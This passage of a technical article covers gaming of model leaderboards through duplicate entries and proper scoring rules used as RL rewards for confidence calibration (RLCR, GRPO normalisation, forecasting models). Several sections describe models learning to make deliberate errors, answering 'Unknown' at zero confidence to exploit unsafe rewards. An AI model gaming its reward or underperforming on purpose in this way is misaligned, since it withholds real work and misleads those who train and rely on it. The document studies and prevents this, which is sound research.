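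Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps any developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. They then simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the models' true quality. One extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. The benefit was larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models.

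Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the platform lowers the higher score to match. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies in advance. If it had put the copy that scored 1069 first, that copy would keep its score. If it had put the other copy first, both would get 1052. Since Cohere could not have known which copy would score higher, its best score would average 1060.5, the same as for a single copy.

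The developer may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. If it ranks the closed model first and that model scores low by chance, the downloadable one loses points too and may miss first place among downloadable models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately on each leaderboard to remove this incentive.

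An honest developer may also not know which of its models is better, and a wrong ranking would distort the scores no matter how many people voted. Another version of the rule therefore ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly favor one model over another. Private testing can help the developer rank its models correctly, as long as the platform collects new votes for the public scores.

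The guarantee assumes that each developer's set of distinct models is fixed. It removes nearly all of the gain from entering copies but does not cover a developer's decision to train more varied models.

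## Proper scoring rules as training rewards

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to reveal how sure it is. A developer can instead ask the model for a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for an honest report. Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, which may seem a problem because convex rewards usually encourage gambling.

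### Convex in beliefs, straight for each report

Let the reward be minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p, and says so, expects a reward of

G(p) = −p(1 − p)

This function is convex. It is 0 when the forecaster is certain and −0.25 when she thinks the chances are even. Savage showed in 1971 that, under technical conditions, every proper score has such a function behind it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give his formula for penalties. As a reward for a report r and an outcome y (1 or 0), it becomes

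S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)·(y − r)

where G′(r) is the slope of G at r. The right-hand side is the straight line that touches the curve G at r.

The forecaster's report selects one of these lines, each tangent to the convex curve G, and her expected reward is the height of that line at her belief p. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report can earn more on average than G(p), and the honest report earns exactly that. Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of p lowers her expected reward by (r − p)².

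Research that may move a forecaster's belief in either direction raises her expected reward, because that reward is a convex function of her belief. If she randomizes her report without learning anything, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two reports, her expected reward falls.

Unlike a proper scoring rule, scoring by the distance between report and outcome rewards forecasters for claiming certainty they don't have. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes an equivalent rule that pays a meteorologist in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. For each possible report, her expected payment plotted against her actual belief is a straight line, and all these lines cross at a belief of one half. Above that point, the report of 100% has the highest expected payment because its line is the steepest.

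### A sum of threshold penalties

A proper score is also a weighted sum of simple penalties, one for each probability at which somebody might act on the forecast. Suppose a person takes an umbrella only if the forecast probability of rain is above a threshold θ. The penalty is 2θ for carrying the umbrella on a dry day, 2(1 − θ) for getting wet without it, and 0 otherwise. Schervish proved in 1989 that weighting the thresholds in different ways produces essentially every proper score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to Fourier analysis, which builds complicated signals out of simple waves.

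Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the day is dry, the penalty is 2θ at each threshold θ below 0.8, and these penalties integrate to 0.64, the square of 0.8.

In this mixture, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.9 changes the decision only for people with thresholds between those numbers. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 would take an umbrella, with an expected penalty of 0.48, when leaving it at home would have an expected penalty of 0.28. Across all thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, the exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. A score based only on the 0.8 threshold would be the same for reports of 0.81 and 0.99, so a strictly proper score has to put weight on practically all thresholds.

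The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than the Brier score does. A forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of solar-flare forecasts, one of which has an infinite average logarithmic score even though its Brier score of 0.184 is better than another set's 0.193. Under both scores, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly, but the scores differ in how heavily they penalize each error, which matters when a developer uses them as rewards.

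### Adding a reward for being correct

Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot choose whether it rains, a model that answers questions can choose the answer on which its confidence is scored. If the only reward is the Brier score of its stated confidence, the model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive the maximum reward of 0. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would receive −0.24 on average.

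Damani and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

R = C − (q − C)²

where q is the stated confidence and C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports this honestly, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

If the model states its true confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0. The model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

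The logarithmic score does not work in the same way. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn

0.2 + 0.2·ln 0.2 + 0.8·ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

on average, while a surely wrong answer at zero confidence still earns 0. Honest attempts pay only if they have more than about a 65% chance of success.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found a general test. A proper reward gives a model no incentive to make deliberate errors if, at a stated confidence of zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward changes with p, its probability of being correct, at a rate equal to the difference between the two rewards. That difference grows with confidence, so if it starts at zero or above, greater accuracy never lowers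 the expected reward.

RLCR only just passes, since correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the developer doubles the Brier term, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1, and deliberate errors earn more on average than honest attempts with less than an even chance of success. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging the penalty rule for abstention over many thresholds gives safe rewards. RLCR is the average that weights each threshold t by 2(1 − t).

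### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained separate copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

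| Training and test | Measure | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
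| Mathematics, five other datasets | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| | Calibration error | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On the training tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and made stated confidence far more reliable. On other tasks, it was more accurate than the right-or-wrong reward after training on HotpotQA and less accurate after training on mathematics. Its calibration error on these other tasks was about half that of the right-or-wrong reward, but stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

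The right-or-wrong reward ignores stated confidence, so it is a weak baseline. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether answers from the model trained with that reward were correct. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to RLCR's, but this approach requires running two large models.

RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Asking the right-or-wrong model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without any analysis.

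### Safe and unsafe rewards compared

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with different combinations of correctness and confidence rewards, and produced the deliberate errors that Damani and colleagues had predicted in theory. The table shows accuracy for one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, on problems from three datasets.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
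|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 75% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier or logarithmic score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 70% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 75% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 times the logarithmic score | 74% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 75% | 51% | 63% | 20% |

Under the unsafe rewards, the model sometimes gave up and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the modified HotpotQA questions, it lost a larger share of its correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. But the same rewards did little harm on BigMath, where accuracy fell only from 32% to 27% even on the hard problems with the full logarithmic score. An unsafe reward creates an incentive to give up, but the model may not learn to act on it during training, and Tan and colleagues leave open what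 determines whether it does.

Developers who prefer the logarithmic score can use it safely if they give it a small weight and keep stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%, because the penalty then has a limit.

Safe rewards differ in how heavily they penalize honest mistakes about confidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, the Brier score lowers its expected reward by 0.04 for stating either 50% or 90% instead of 70%. An alternative reward gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Under this reward, the loss is 0.05 for stating 50% and 0.13 for stating 90%, so a model that cannot judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily usually produced less overconfident models. But the alternative reward also cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath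 problems to 33%, so a reward that passes the test for safety does not necessarily help a model learn well.

### How the training algorithm can undo a proper score

When group-relative training samples several forecasts of the same event, dividing by the group's standard deviation can reward exaggeration even if the scoring rule is proper.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, in a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between them. The better forecast therefore gets the same credit whatever the margin. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, an average of +0.4, so training makes that forecast more likely. Without the division, it gets +0.04 or −0.16 under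 the Brier score, an average of −0.02, so training correctly makes it less likely.

Larger groups retain some information about the margin, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the distortion persists. Let r₁ be a forecast's reward if the event happens, and let μ₁ and σ₁ be the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. Let r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ be the same quantities if it does not happen. In a large group, the forecast's expected advantage is approximately

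p·(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)·(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

When most forecasts are above one half, the standard deviation of the rewards is larger if the event doesn't happen (σ₀) than if it does (σ₁). Dividing by σ₀ then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

If the forecasts cluster tightly around a value m, the formula implies that training with either the Brier or the logarithmic score pushes them toward a probability whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of m. The odds of p are p/(1 − p). With a true probability of 0.7 and forecasts already at 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and so on toward certainty.

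Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of yes-or-no questions, each with its own true probability. With the division, the model learned to forecast 99%, the highest value allowed, for every category with a true probability above one half, and 1% for every category below. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Both tests used the logarithmic score as the reward.

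| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-relative, with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| Group-relative, without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other samples, and PPO compares it with a prediction from a second network. Neither divides the difference by the standard deviation. Accuracy, measured here as the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, hardly differs between methods, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem.

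Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the theory in *AlphaBet* to events with more than two possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, with and without the division, and found that the division made its forecasts too extreme under both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

Dropping the division can make training less stable. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Penalizing such text and training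 on more questions reduced both problems.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early to prevent extreme forecasts. This would interrupt the drift toward such forecasts, but removing the division eliminates one of its causes.

If a model outputs a probability directly instead of writing it in text, and the correct labels are known, developers can adjust its parameters to improve the proper score without sampling forecasts. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method because it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise from sampling. The method does not suit a model that has to search and reason before it forecasts.

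### Training forecasters on real outcomes

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The average of seven forecasts from their best model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price at the same moment scored 0.151, so the trained model closed less than half of the gap between the original model and the market. In the follow-up paper *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error.

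Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, using the Brier score without the division. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models it was compared with. Mantic found the Brier score more stable than the logarithmic score, possibly because its penalties are bounded.

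These two projects gave the model its evidence. A proper score also rewards gathering better evidence, and newer projects let the model search for its own. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. These scores add up the errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.

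Ye and colleagues then measured separately how much the training improved the model's search for articles and its use of them. Given the same articles, the trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the original model's. Replacing the original model's articles with the trained model's improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model made the forecasts. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, although the training also improved the search.

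Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, and its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. That difference is too small to show which model forecasts better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live questions, day by day as the outcomes arrive, and also reports better predictions. It gives an invalid answer a reward of −1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong.

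### Confidence that a model states but does not use

RLCR rewards a model for stating its confidence but requires it to always answer, so the reward does not teach it to withhold doubtful answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models often answer even when they state low confidence, so a user or a separate program has to reject answers below a confidence threshold.

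This depends on how well the model is calibrated. If a model overstates its confidence by 21 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks, the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right only 54% of the time. Damani and colleagues also asked their model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidence in mutually exclusive answers. On unfamiliar tasks the total was often above 100%, though closer to 100% than when the model was rewarded only for being right.

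A proper score also stops encouraging honest forecasts if only the best of several forecasts earns the reward, as in a contest with one prize. Suppose a developer trains a model on the best of four forecasts of an event with a probability of one half. Four honest forecasts of 50% have a best Brier score of 0.25. If the model instead picks 0% or 100% at random each time, at least one forecast is usually exactly right, and the expected best score is 0.0625. Nobody can identify that forecast before the event, so a user who asks for one forecast gets an expected score of 0.50, twice as bad as the honest forecast.
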